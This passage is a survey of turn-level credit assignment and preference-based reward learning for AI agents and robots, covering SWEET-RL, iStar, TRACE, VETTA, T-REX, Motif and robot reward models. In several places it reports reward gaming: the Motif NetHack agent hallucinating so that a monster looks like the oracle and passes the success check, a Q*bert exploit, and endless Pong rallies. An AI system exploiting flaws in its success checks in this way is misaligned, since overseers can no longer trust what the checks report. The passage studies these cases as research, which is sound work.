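*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks where the user's request leaves out important details. In the programming half of its benchmark, ColBench, the agent receives a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask questions and write the code. A larger language model plays the user, with access to the reference code, and answers questions briefly but does not write code. The agent succeeds if its function passes all ten hidden tests.

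Suppose the function calculates a delivery charge, and the reference code makes delivery free for orders above $50. The description doesn't mention this rule, so the agent will probably fail unless it asks about free delivery. From the conversation alone, that question looks no more useful than one about rounding.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train a *critic*, a model that scores turns, and give it the reference code as an extra input. The agent never has access to this code. The critic's score for a turn is

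A(o_t, a_t, c) = (1/L) · Σ_l log [ π_θ(a_t,l | o_t, a_t,<l, c) / π_ref(a_t,l | o_t, a_t,<l, c) ]

Here o_t is the conversation so far, a_t is the agent's reply, a_t,l is the l-th of its L tokens, a_t,<l is the part of the reply before that token, and c is the hidden information. The critic π_θ is a language model, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The score is the average change in the log-probability of the reply's tokens. It starts at zero for every reply and rises if training makes the reply more probable.

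To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues pair two episodes on the same task and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

loss = −log σ( β·Σ_t A(turn t of the better episode) − β·Σ_t A(turn t of the worse episode) )

The table shows invented numbers for two attempts at the delivery function.

| Attempt | Turn | Tokens | Sum of log-ratios | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Asks about free delivery | 10 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
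| Better | Writes a correct function | 100 | +5.0 | +0.05 |
| Worse | Asks about rounding | 10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Worse | Leaves out free delivery | 100 | −10.0 | −0.10 |

The totals are +0.25 and −0.20. With β = 0.1, the value Zhou and colleagues use, the predicted chance that the better attempt wins is σ(0.045), or 51%. Because per-token averages are small, these predictions will tend to stay close to 50% even for a useful critic. This matters little here, because Zhou and colleagues use the scores only to rank alternative replies at the same turn.

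They call the score an advantage and prove that, in a deterministic environment, the loss is the same for advantages as for rewards. The comparisons therefore do not show which of the two the critic has learned.

### Training the agent on the critic's scores

Once the critic is ready, Zhou and colleagues train the agent in four steps:

1. At each turn of a recorded conversation, the agent proposes 16 replies.
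2. The critic scores them, using the reference code.
3. The researchers draw one reply at random from the top half and one from the bottom half.
4. They train the agent to prefer the first reply to the second.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the agent. A reply's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the agent to its probability under the reference policy. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.

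None of these steps requires new conversations with a user. For the programming task, Zhou and colleagues used 15,000 conversations that an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters had already produced.

A critic with access to the answer might reward lucky guesses. If the agent assumes without asking that delivery is free above $50, the critic can give that guess a high score because the reference code uses the same threshold. In another task with the same description, the threshold might be $100, and the same guess would get a low score. Zhou and colleagues prove that such errors average out in a policy gradient if the critic gives the true advantages. Their agent learns from ranked pairs, not a policy gradient, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their method.

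### Results on ColBench

In the other half of ColBench, the agent designs a web page. An automatic score measures how similar an image of the page is to an image of a reference page. An agent wins against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, if its page is closer to the reference. ColBench has 1,000 test tasks for programming and 500 for web design. The trained agents below all start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

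| Agent | Programming success (%) | Web design win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without training | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitation of successful episodes | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o without training | 40.4 | 50.0 |

Multi-turn DPO is the most informative baseline because it also learns from pairs of whole episodes but trains the agent on them directly, without scoring turns. SWEET-RL beats it by 6.0 points in programming and 5.4 in web design. With 1,000 test tasks, a 6-point gap is unlikely to come only from the choice of tasks. But Zhou and colleagues report only one figure per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

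The web design figures also do not account for anything the similarity measure leaves out. No person judged the pages for this comparison, so a higher win rate does not necessarily mean that users would like the pages better.

SWEET-RL's advantage over multi-turn DPO shrank to 3.8 points when Zhou and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the smaller model's conversations. With only 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO, which they attribute to the amount of data the critic needs.

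### What produced the gain

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the programming task.

| Version | Tests passed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 |
| New output layer instead of token probabilities | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Critic without the reference code | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| No division by reply length | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Multi-turn DPO, for comparison | 48.0 | 34.4 |

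Without the reference code, the critic still learned turn scores from the same comparisons, but the agent did no better than one trained without any turn scores. The benefit of turn-level credit in this experiment therefore depended on the reference code. Without the division by L, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter until it almost never succeeded.

To test the pairwise loss, Zhou and colleagues trained another critic to predict the chance of success directly, again with access to the reference code. They then had a fixed agent propose several replies at each turn and carried out the reply a critic scored highest. As the number of proposals grew, the success rate rose much more with the pairwise critic than with the success predictor.

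However, the success predictor also used a new output layer instead of the model's token probabilities. In the table, changing the output layer lowers performance by 4.2 points even when the pairwise loss stays the same. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of pairing from that of the output layer.

The same test included an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama as a judge, which had access to the reference code and compared the proposed replies in pairs. Using this judge raised success somewhat, but the length and format of a reply easily misled it.

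### iStar: step rewards from successes and failures

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use neither hidden information nor a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their agent practises in a simulated environment while a second language model, the reward model, learns from the agent's successes and failures. In this method, called iStar, the reward for step t is

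r_t = β · log [ π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history) ]

Here π_φ is the reward model and π_old is the agent policy that produced the episode. This is an *implicit reward* because it comes from the ratio of two probabilities rather than from a network that outputs a score. The action a_t includes both the agent's written reasoning and its move.

The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The environment's responses don't depend on which model chose the actions, so they cancel in the ratio:

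log [ π_φ(episode) / π_old(episode) ] = Σ_t log [ π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history) ]

Applying the DPO loss to pairs of episodes is therefore the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which each episode's score is the sum of its step rewards.

This form also restricts how the total can be divided among the steps. A model's probabilities for all possible actions add up to 1, so it cannot make every action more probable. In an environment without randomness, only one of the shaped versions of a reward gives probabilities that add up to 1 in every state. That version follows from the mathematical form of the reward, and the comparisons provide no evidence that it credits the steps correctly.

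In the experiments, the agent attempts each task eight times. The outcome of each attempt provides its outcome advantage A_E, calculated as in GRPO. The step advantage A_S is the step's reward minus the average reward of all steps in the group, divided by their standard deviation. The agent then trains on

A(a_t) = A_E(episode) + α · A_S(a_t)

with α = 1. For example, suppose the agent has to buy a blue cotton shirt and makes only two attempts. The probability ratios below are invented, and β is 0.05, as in the experiments.

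| Attempt | Step | Ratio | r_t | A_S | A_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Searches for blue cotton shirts | 1.5 | +0.020 | +0.65 | +1 | +1.65 |
| Succeeds | Opens an unrelated product | 0.5 | −0.035 | −1.03 | +1 | −0.03 |
| Succeeds | Buys the shirt in blue | 2.0 | +0.035 | +1.10 | +1 | +2.10 |
| Fails | Searches for blue cotton shirts | 1.5 | +0.020 | +0.65 | −1 | −0.35 |
| Fails | Buys without choosing a colour | 0.4 | −0.046 | −1.37 | −1 | −2.37 |

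With GRPO alone, the unrelated product would get as much credit as the purchase, and the search in the failed attempt would get the full penalty. The step advantages remove nearly all the credit for the unrelated product and about two thirds of the penalty for the search.

The step rewards can also help when all eight attempts at a task fail. The outcome advantages are then zero, but the reward model can still score some steps above others because of what it learned on other tasks. However, a group of failures gives the reward model no new pairs, so an agent that never succeeded at any task would have nothing to learn from.

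A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it scales the step rewards to the same typical size in every group, whether the differences between them are meaningful or mostly noise.

### Results in three environments

Liu and colleagues tested iStar in a simulated shop (WebShop), a puzzle (VisualSokoban) and a set of conversations. WebShop has over a million products and more than 12,000 shopping instructions. In VisualSokoban, the agent has to push boxes onto marked squares and can get permanently stuck. The table gives success rates over three training runs of models with 7 billion parameters.

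| Method | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| PPO | 78.2 ± 4.5 | |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

PPO is a policy-gradient method with a learned critic. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others. GiGPO adds comparisons between steps that different attempts took from the same state, and PRIME learns an implicit reward for every token.

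Adding iStar to RLOO raised the success rate by 9.1 points in WebShop and 5.4 in VisualSokoban, much more than the variation between runs. The 2.4-point lead over GiGPO in WebShop is smaller than that variation. Liu and colleagues report each run's best validation score, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

The VisualSokoban agent works from images, but its reward model was a text-only version of Qwen. The reward model presumably scored moves largely from the agent's written reasoning, so it is doubtful that the step rewards measured how much each move helped to solve the puzzle, even though the agent improved.

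The conversations came from SOTOPIA, in which two characters with private goals talk. GPT-4o rates how well a character achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10, and Liu and colleagues counted ratings above 6 as successes when forming pairs. They report improvements of 14% when the agent talks to a copy of itself and 48% when it talks to GPT-4o. But on the hard scenarios behind these claims, the average rating rose from 7.92 to 8.06 (1.8%) and from 6.68 to 7.16 (7.2%).

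### Removing the step rewards

Liu and colleagues also tested variations of iStar, with one training run each.

| Version | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Puzzle's own step rewards | | 87.5 |
| Step rewards added to the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Implicit rewards for tokens | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The puzzle's own rewards add 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and subtract 1 point for pushing it off and 0.1 for every step. Liu and colleagues call these "ground-truth" rewards, but they are hand-written rules that do not account for whether a move leaves the puzzle solvable. The table includes no agent trained on step rewards alone, so it does not show how much iStar depends on the outcome advantage.

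None of these versions replaces the pairwise loss. PRIME is the closest comparison, since its reward model learns to classify single attempts as successes or failures. Its WebShop success rate is 81.5%, almost the same as the 82.0% for token-level rewards trained on pairs. This suggests that scoring whole steps instead of tokens contributed more to iStar's result than pairing did. The evidence is weak because the 82.0% figure comes from a single run and the two systems may differ in other ways.

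According to Liu and colleagues, iStar reached RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many training steps. Each iStar step also trains a second model of the same size, so the saving in computation is smaller, if any.

### Turn credit without comparisons

Other researchers assign credit to individual turns without fitting a reward to pairwise comparisons. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for agents that search many documents to find a short answer. Its training episodes contain up to 60 tool calls.

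After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability ℓ_k of the correct answer's tokens, given everything the agent has found so far. Tao and colleagues define the remaining gap as d_k = −ℓ_k + 0.1 and give the next call the credit

δ_k = log(d_k / d_(k+1))

A call that raises the answer's log-probability from −0.2 to −0.1 gets a credit of log(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.41. A rise from −5.1 to −5.0 gets only 0.02, because the answer is still very improbable.

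The credits in an episode add up to log(d_0 / d_T), where T is the number of calls, so the agent gains nothing from extra searches that leave the probability unchanged. This scheme is close to potential-based shaping, but the potential is not zero at the end of an episode, and the version Tao and colleagues train averages the credit over up to three calls and mixes in the outcome. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policies therefore does not strictly apply.

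On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 35.6%. GRPO reached 30.0% with the same data, tools and outcome reward. Tao and colleagues also tried a simpler form of shaping, which rewards the raw change in the log-likelihood of the reference answer, and it scored 32.4%. That result comes from a single training run, so the 2.4-point gain over GRPO is only suggestive.

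*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) takes a more traditional approach and trains a critic by regression to predict the return the agent will get from each point on. The critic makes one prediction before each reply and one before each token. A reply's advantage is high if the rewards and later predictions turn out better than the critic predicted before the reply.

Chen and colleagues then adjust the credit for each token. They subtract the reply's average advantage from each token's advantage, so the adjustment redistributes credit within the reply without changing the reply's average credit. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, VETTA succeeded in 76.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 75.2% for GiGPO and 74.8% for a version of PPO that passes token-level credit across turns.

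VETTA's performance depended heavily on how it combined the two kinds of credit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 72.8% with the adjustment described above, but only 55.0% when Chen and colleagues added the two advantages without subtracting the average. An agent that used only turn-level credit, from a critic trained only on turn values, reached 68.0%.

### Are comparisons necessary?

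TRACE and VETTA show that an agent can benefit from turn-level credit without a reward function learned from pairwise comparisons, though each method needs something besides the final score.

| Method | Source of turn credit | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL | Pairs of episodes | A reference solution |
| iStar | Pairs of episodes | Both successes and failures, and a second model trained throughout |
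| TRACE | Likelihood of the answer | A short, known answer |
| VETTA | Predicted returns | A critic trained throughout |
| GiGPO | Steps taken from the same state | States that recur in several attempts |

VETTA's critic has an easier task than the one Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success, which generalised poorly, so the two results need not conflict. Zhou and colleagues' critic learned from a fixed set of conversations and had to judge replies in new tasks. Chen and colleagues keep updating VETTA's critic on the current agent's episodes and use it to assign credit in those same episodes. Predicting returns may therefore work well when an agent can keep practising but less well when developers have only a small set of recordings.

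Pairs were not strictly necessary in the SWEET-RL and iStar experiments either, because every task had a numerical score. SWEET-RL and iStar converted unit tests, image similarity and GPT-4o's ratings into pairs, which discarded the size of the differences. Even in SOTOPIA, which has no reference answers and few recurring states, PPO could learn directly from the ratings. With a Llama model talking to itself in the hard scenarios, PPO averaged 7.76 and iStar averaged 8.06. Comparisons are harder to replace when a judge can say which episode is better but cannot reliably score either one.

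The experiments from late 2026 do not show which approach is best. TRACE and VETTA were compared with GRPO and versions of GiGPO, but not with SWEET-RL or iStar. The published WebShop scores are not directly comparable across papers, even for the same 7-billion-parameter model, because they depend on the set-up. GRPO scores 80.1% in the iStar comparison and 66.1% in the VETTA comparison, while GiGPO scores 84.1% and 75.2%. iStar's 86.5% is 10.5 points higher than VETTA's 76.0%, but GRPO's score differs by 14 points between the two set-ups.

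A cleaner test would train two critics with the same model, output layer, data and hidden information. One would learn from pairwise comparisons and the other from the scores themselves.

### Budgets, uncertainty and tests of the credit

Zhang audited both the methods and the quality of evidence in the 42 papers. Zhang checked whether each paper compares methods on equal budgets, reports the added overhead and the uncertainty, and explains how episodes were replayed. Zhang found gaps in this reporting and chose not to rank the methods by their published results.

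The same criteria bring out differences between the four papers discussed here.

| Method | Match with baselines | Uncertainty | Test of the turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL | Same conversations, but only SWEET-RL uses the reference solution | One figure per method | Success when the agent carries out the critic's preferred replies |
| iStar | Same training settings, plus a second model | Three training runs, but one for most ablations | Performance of the trained agent |
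| TRACE | Same data, tools and outcome reward, plus scoring by a frozen model | Single runs for ablations | Performance of the trained agent |
| VETTA | Same base model, but some baseline figures come from an earlier paper | Three samples of replies from each trained agent | Performance of the trained agent |

VETTA's error bars show how much results vary when the same trained agent generates its replies again, not how much they would vary if Chen and colleagues repeated the training. The 0.8-point lead over GiGPO in WebShop could therefore be due to chance, even though the error bar for VETTA is only 0.6.

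Better performance after training is also indirect evidence that the credit assigned to each turn is correct, because rewards can help an agent by encouraging exploration or shorter episodes even if they misjudge particular turns. Zhang classifies probability ratios and critics' scores as proxies for a turn's effect unless researchers have checked them against what happens when the agent acts differently from the same state.

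The test in which SWEET-RL's critic chooses the agent's replies comes closest to such a check. It shows that the critic's choices improve success over a whole conversation, but it doesn't show whether the score for any single turn matches that turn's effect. Researchers could find out by restarting the delivery task from its first turn with each of the two questions and comparing how often the agent succeeds.

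## Comparisons judged by people and by models in games and robotics

SWEET-RL and iStar built their pairs from scores, so their labels could reflect only what the scores measured. When a person or another model judges which episode is better, the label can also reflect aims that the metric omits. But developers have to pay for the judgments and accept the judge's mistakes. In games and simulated robotics, researchers can measure how much those mistakes matter by hiding the true score during training and using it afterwards to check the result.

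### Four sources of labels

| Source | What it can add to the metric | Typical errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric scores | Nothing | Gaps in the metric | Almost none |
| People | Anything they can see and care about | Slips, disagreements, things a video doesn't show | Working time |
| Language or vision models | What the prompt asks for, if the model can recognise it | Misread scenes, sensitivity to wording | Computation |
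| Known order of demonstrations | The aim that produced the order | An order that doesn't match quality | Recording the demonstrations |

A metric can easily label pairs of episodes, but only when their scores differ. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a test on recordings of real robots, where each pair consisted of a success and a failure. Many tasks in the data set had too few recordings or far more failures than successes.

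People can judge qualities that a metric misses, as in CASPI's trial with 40 human comparisons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its hand-written reward does not explicitly include smooth movement or a comfortable distance from obstacles. After the researchers added a reward learned from human comparisons, the robot took shorter paths and reached the goal more often in 30 test runs.

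Human labels are harder to get from users of a live service. In 2012, a Japanese team asked users to rank pairs of dialogues, but Su and colleagues later considered this too costly for real applications.

### People comparing short clips

Christiano and colleagues made human comparisons affordable in 2017 by asking about only a tiny fraction of what the agent did. Three processes ran at the same time:

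1. The agent acted in its environment and trained on the current learned reward.
2. The software showed a person pairs of short clips from the agent's episodes. The person chose one, declared a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The reward network trained on the answers collected so far.

The researchers chose the pairs by training several copies of the reward network on different samples of the answers and asking about clips on which the copies disagreed. Choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks.

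Contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair. They gave 700 answers for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between half an hour and five hours. At the US minimum wage, the labels for one game cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

On the eight robot tasks, 700 human labels produced agents almost as good as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels computed from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, and so guided the agents earlier.

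In a task where a four-legged robot called Ant had to walk, human labels worked much better than labels from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. The original rewards for these robots penalised large forces at the joints as well, but the researchers removed that penalty because people can't see such forces in a video.

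Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. With labels computed from the true score, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but did not match it on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of computed labels, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to complete the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

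The racing game Enduro is the most informative case for sparse rewards. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores. Labels computed from the score did not solve this problem. Human labels did, because people favoured clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, even if it hadn't overtaken yet. Comparison by itself therefore did little for sparsity in this game, and the improvement came from what people knew about driving. (Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, and a different algorithm learned the game about as well from the score alone.)

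Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training, when the clips showed only a weak agent's play, gave poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies.

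Comparisons had no consistent advantage over fitted scores in Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. This removed the differences in scale that probably made scores hard to fit in the robot tasks.

### Ranked demonstrations

A person had to answer questions throughout these agents' training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with T-REX, a method that needs only a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

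For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 episodes from an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They cut about 6,000 pairs of excerpts from these episodes, each excerpt 50 to 100 observations long, and labeled the excerpt from the higher-ranked episode as better. Some of these labels must be wrong, since a bad episode can contain a good passage, but the large number of pairs helps average out the errors.

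The excerpt from the better episode also never started earlier in the game than the excerpt from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this restriction improved the results, probably because it encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. It also builds in the assumption that later parts of the game are better than earlier ones.

A new agent then trained on the learned reward, without the game's score. The table gives the best demonstration's score and the T-REX agent's average score for each game.

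| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. An agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations would have been unlikely to do this, because it would have been trying to match them. But the demonstrations were deliberately poor, and each T-REX result is the best of three training runs.

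A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward was accurate. On Q*bert, the reward predicted the scores of better episodes poorly, but the agent still learned to score points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. On Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

T-REX did not need perfect rankings. Brown and colleagues asked six online workers to compare each pair of demonstrations and used the most common answer. Depending on the game, 63% to 88% of these labels agreed with the true scores, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. For simulated robots, they also ranked episodes only by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that it improved with practice. This mostly worked about as well as the true ranking.

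### A language model as the judge

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead of people to judge comparisons, and trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult computer game in which a character explores a dungeon that is different every time. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, and asked which was better for the player.

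They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to its answers. The comparisons were between single moments, so there was no total reward to divide among steps. They then set low rewards to zero and divided each remaining reward by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode, which discouraged the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly.

An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The score rewards going deeper into the dungeon, so the agent trained on it descended quickly and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences fought more, gained more experience and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues explain that these preferences favoured events that lead to progress later. For instance, opening a door is useful mainly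 because of what may be behind it. Such a reward is closer to the value of a state than to an ordinary reward, which makes credit assignment easier.

The difference was larger when the game's own reward was sparse. In two tasks, the agent received a reward only on reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with an added bonus for novelty, but the Motif agents made substantial progress.

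In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives below the fifth level. With both rewards, it succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular monster, kill it and eat its body, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent stood next to another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the oracle. The software's success check then marked the task complete.

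Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because neither reward produced this behaviour on its own. The fault was in the task's metric, which tested whether the oracle appeared to be nearby. An agent trained on the sparse reward alone never learned to exploit this flaw. The added reward helped the agent survive for thousands of turns, long enough to find it. Supplementing a sparse reward can therefore expose a flaw in the metric that less skilled agents had not found.

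The exploit also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers rephrased it without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. They could also steer the agent deliberately. When they asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the agent collected 106% more gold than with a prompt that gave no hints about the game.

### Robot reward models in 2025 and 2026

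Researchers have since applied model judges to real robots, where a reward usually must come from camera images. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls hand-written rewards "notoriously hard" in this setting. The judge is typically a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. It no longer needs written captions, but it can misinterpret the images.

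In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot that is supposed to put an onion in a pot leaves the onion on the table and puts an egg on the pot instead. On a scale from 1 to 5, four vision-language models rated this failure 4, 5, 5 and 5. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns a weakness like Motif's, in which the same episode can get contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. Because ratings can also jump between similar images, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes general vision-language models as better suited to coarse judgments than to rewarding every step.

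Developers have tried several ways to train more reliable judges. One model, VLAC, compares two images from the same task and estimates how much progress the robot made between them. According to *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), success rates on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes.

*RoboReward* (2026) describes a model that rates each finished episode from 1 to 5 instead of making comparisons. The robot receives this rating as its only reward. Training on it raised success from 5% to 50% at picking up and placing a toy monkey, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. A robot can therefore improve a lot from one rating per episode.

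Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combined ratings of progress with comparisons of whole episodes. They collected more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot and human bodies. For successful demonstrations, they assumed that progress rises steadily with time, so a frame halfway through gets a label of 0.5. This rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, so they used failures only in comparisons. They produced the labels without asking people, in three ways:

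- A successful episode beats a failed one on the same task.
- An episode that follows the instruction beats one that carries out a different instruction.
- A normal video beats a copy in which part of the action runs backwards.

Robometer takes its step rewards from a network output that estimates progress at each frame, whereas CASPI divides a total into step rewards. A second output predicts which of two episodes is better. The comparisons affect the progress estimates only because the two outputs share most of the network.

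Liang and colleagues used 976 new episodes from three institutions to test whether the comparisons helped. They measured how well the final progress estimates put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in order. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | Ranking | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
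| With comparisons, but no failed episodes | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions tracked progress in successful episodes about equally well, so the comparisons mainly taught the model to recognise failure.

On a real robot arm, Liang and colleagues tested Robometer and RoboReward, using each both to reward the robot and to decide when it had succeeded. On a simple task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward, which was no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

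### Comparing moments within one episode

A robot can do most of a task correctly and still fail, or drop the object along the way and still succeed. Comparing a failed episode with a successful one doesn't show when the robot did well or badly. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares moments within the same episode.

Suppose a robot is moving a cup to a shelf, drops it on the table and picks it up again. It is hard to say what percentage of the task remains after the drop, but the robot has clearly made less progress than just before it. Annotators mark the drop and the recovery, and training applies a penalty if the estimated progress p after the drop is too high:

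penalty = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

Here p_before and p_recovered are the model's own estimates for the moments before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a fixed margin. If these estimates are 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, an estimate of 0.65 after the drop gives a penalty of 0.15², or 0.0225. An estimate of 0.5 or lower gives no penalty.

Successful episodes without such events still receive labels based on elapsed time. The robot's reward is the task's success reward plus the change in estimated progress. This is potential-based shaping, so the robot cannot gain reward by repeatedly dropping the cup and picking it up.

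To find out which labels helped, Nie and colleagues trained several reward models from the same starting point and used them to train agents on four simulated robot manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They report the average success rate over the course of training.

| Labels | Average success over training |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons of whole episodes | 19.4% |
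| Elapsed time and comparisons within episodes | 36.7% |

Comparisons of whole episodes added nothing here, even though they used the same additional episodes. However, the test did not control for the amount of information, since a marked drop shows when something went wrong and an episode comparison does not. Marking these events is quick on a small scale, as annotating five imperfect episodes took about a minute for each real-robot task.

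Comparisons within episodes were not enough by themselves either. A model trained further on them alone got the order right more often than the other models, but its estimates varied by an average of only 0.002 within an episode. The resulting rewards were too small to guide the agent, and elapsed time supplied the missing scale.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents learned faster with comparisons of whole episodes and failed attempts than with progress labels alone. They trained agents from scratch on two LIBERO tasks. Nie and colleagues used other tasks and added corrections to an already trained agent, and it is unclear which difference matters.

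### What the tests show about sparsity

Most of the real-robot results above compare a trained robot with the same robot before training, or one reward model with another. Testing whether a denser reward helps requires a control that trains for equally long on success alone, which Nie and colleagues included. Their table of simulated results also covers Robo-Dopamine, another model that estimates progress from images. Each real-robot figure is an average over three tasks after 30 minutes of training.

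| Tasks | Success reward only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 47.4% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% | 40.9% | 54.6% |
| Real robot, inserting plugs and parts | 23.3% | | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Real robot, handling objects | 66.7% | | 81.7% | 90.0% |

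Event2Reward did best in every row. But on LIBERO-Goal, Robometer's dense reward led to a success rate 10 points lower than the sparse reward did, a difference of more than three standard errors. A reward at every step helps only if it usually rises when the robot makes progress, and one that rises while the robot is losing progress can be worse than no guidance.

Part of the gain from the learned rewards may come from extra data rather than from their density. Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward and Robometer with 200 recorded episodes for each group of LIBERO tasks and ten for each real task. The agents with only a success reward did not benefit from these recordings, which developers could also have used to train the agent directly.

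These tests mostly measure how fast agents learn. Liang and colleagues chose their two LIBERO tasks because agents with a sparse reward eventually succeed nearly every time. With Robometer's reward, agents needed a quarter to half as much practice. In a single trial by Nie and colleagues, a robot learned to insert a plug reliably in 15 minutes with Event2Reward and in about 45 minutes with the success reward. Saving half an hour per task is useful on a real robot. Motif's dungeon tasks were the only ones where agents had some success with the added reward and none without it.

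The robot tests also don't show whether the learned rewards capture anything that the success rate omits, because researchers scored them by success rate. Liang and colleagues point out that Robometer works from video and has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness. If a robot inserts a plug but strains the socket, the attempt counts as a success, and a reward model that receives only camera images may not detect the damage.

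## Whether learned rewards avoid gaming

Learned rewards have gaps, just as success rates do, and training may lead the agent into them.

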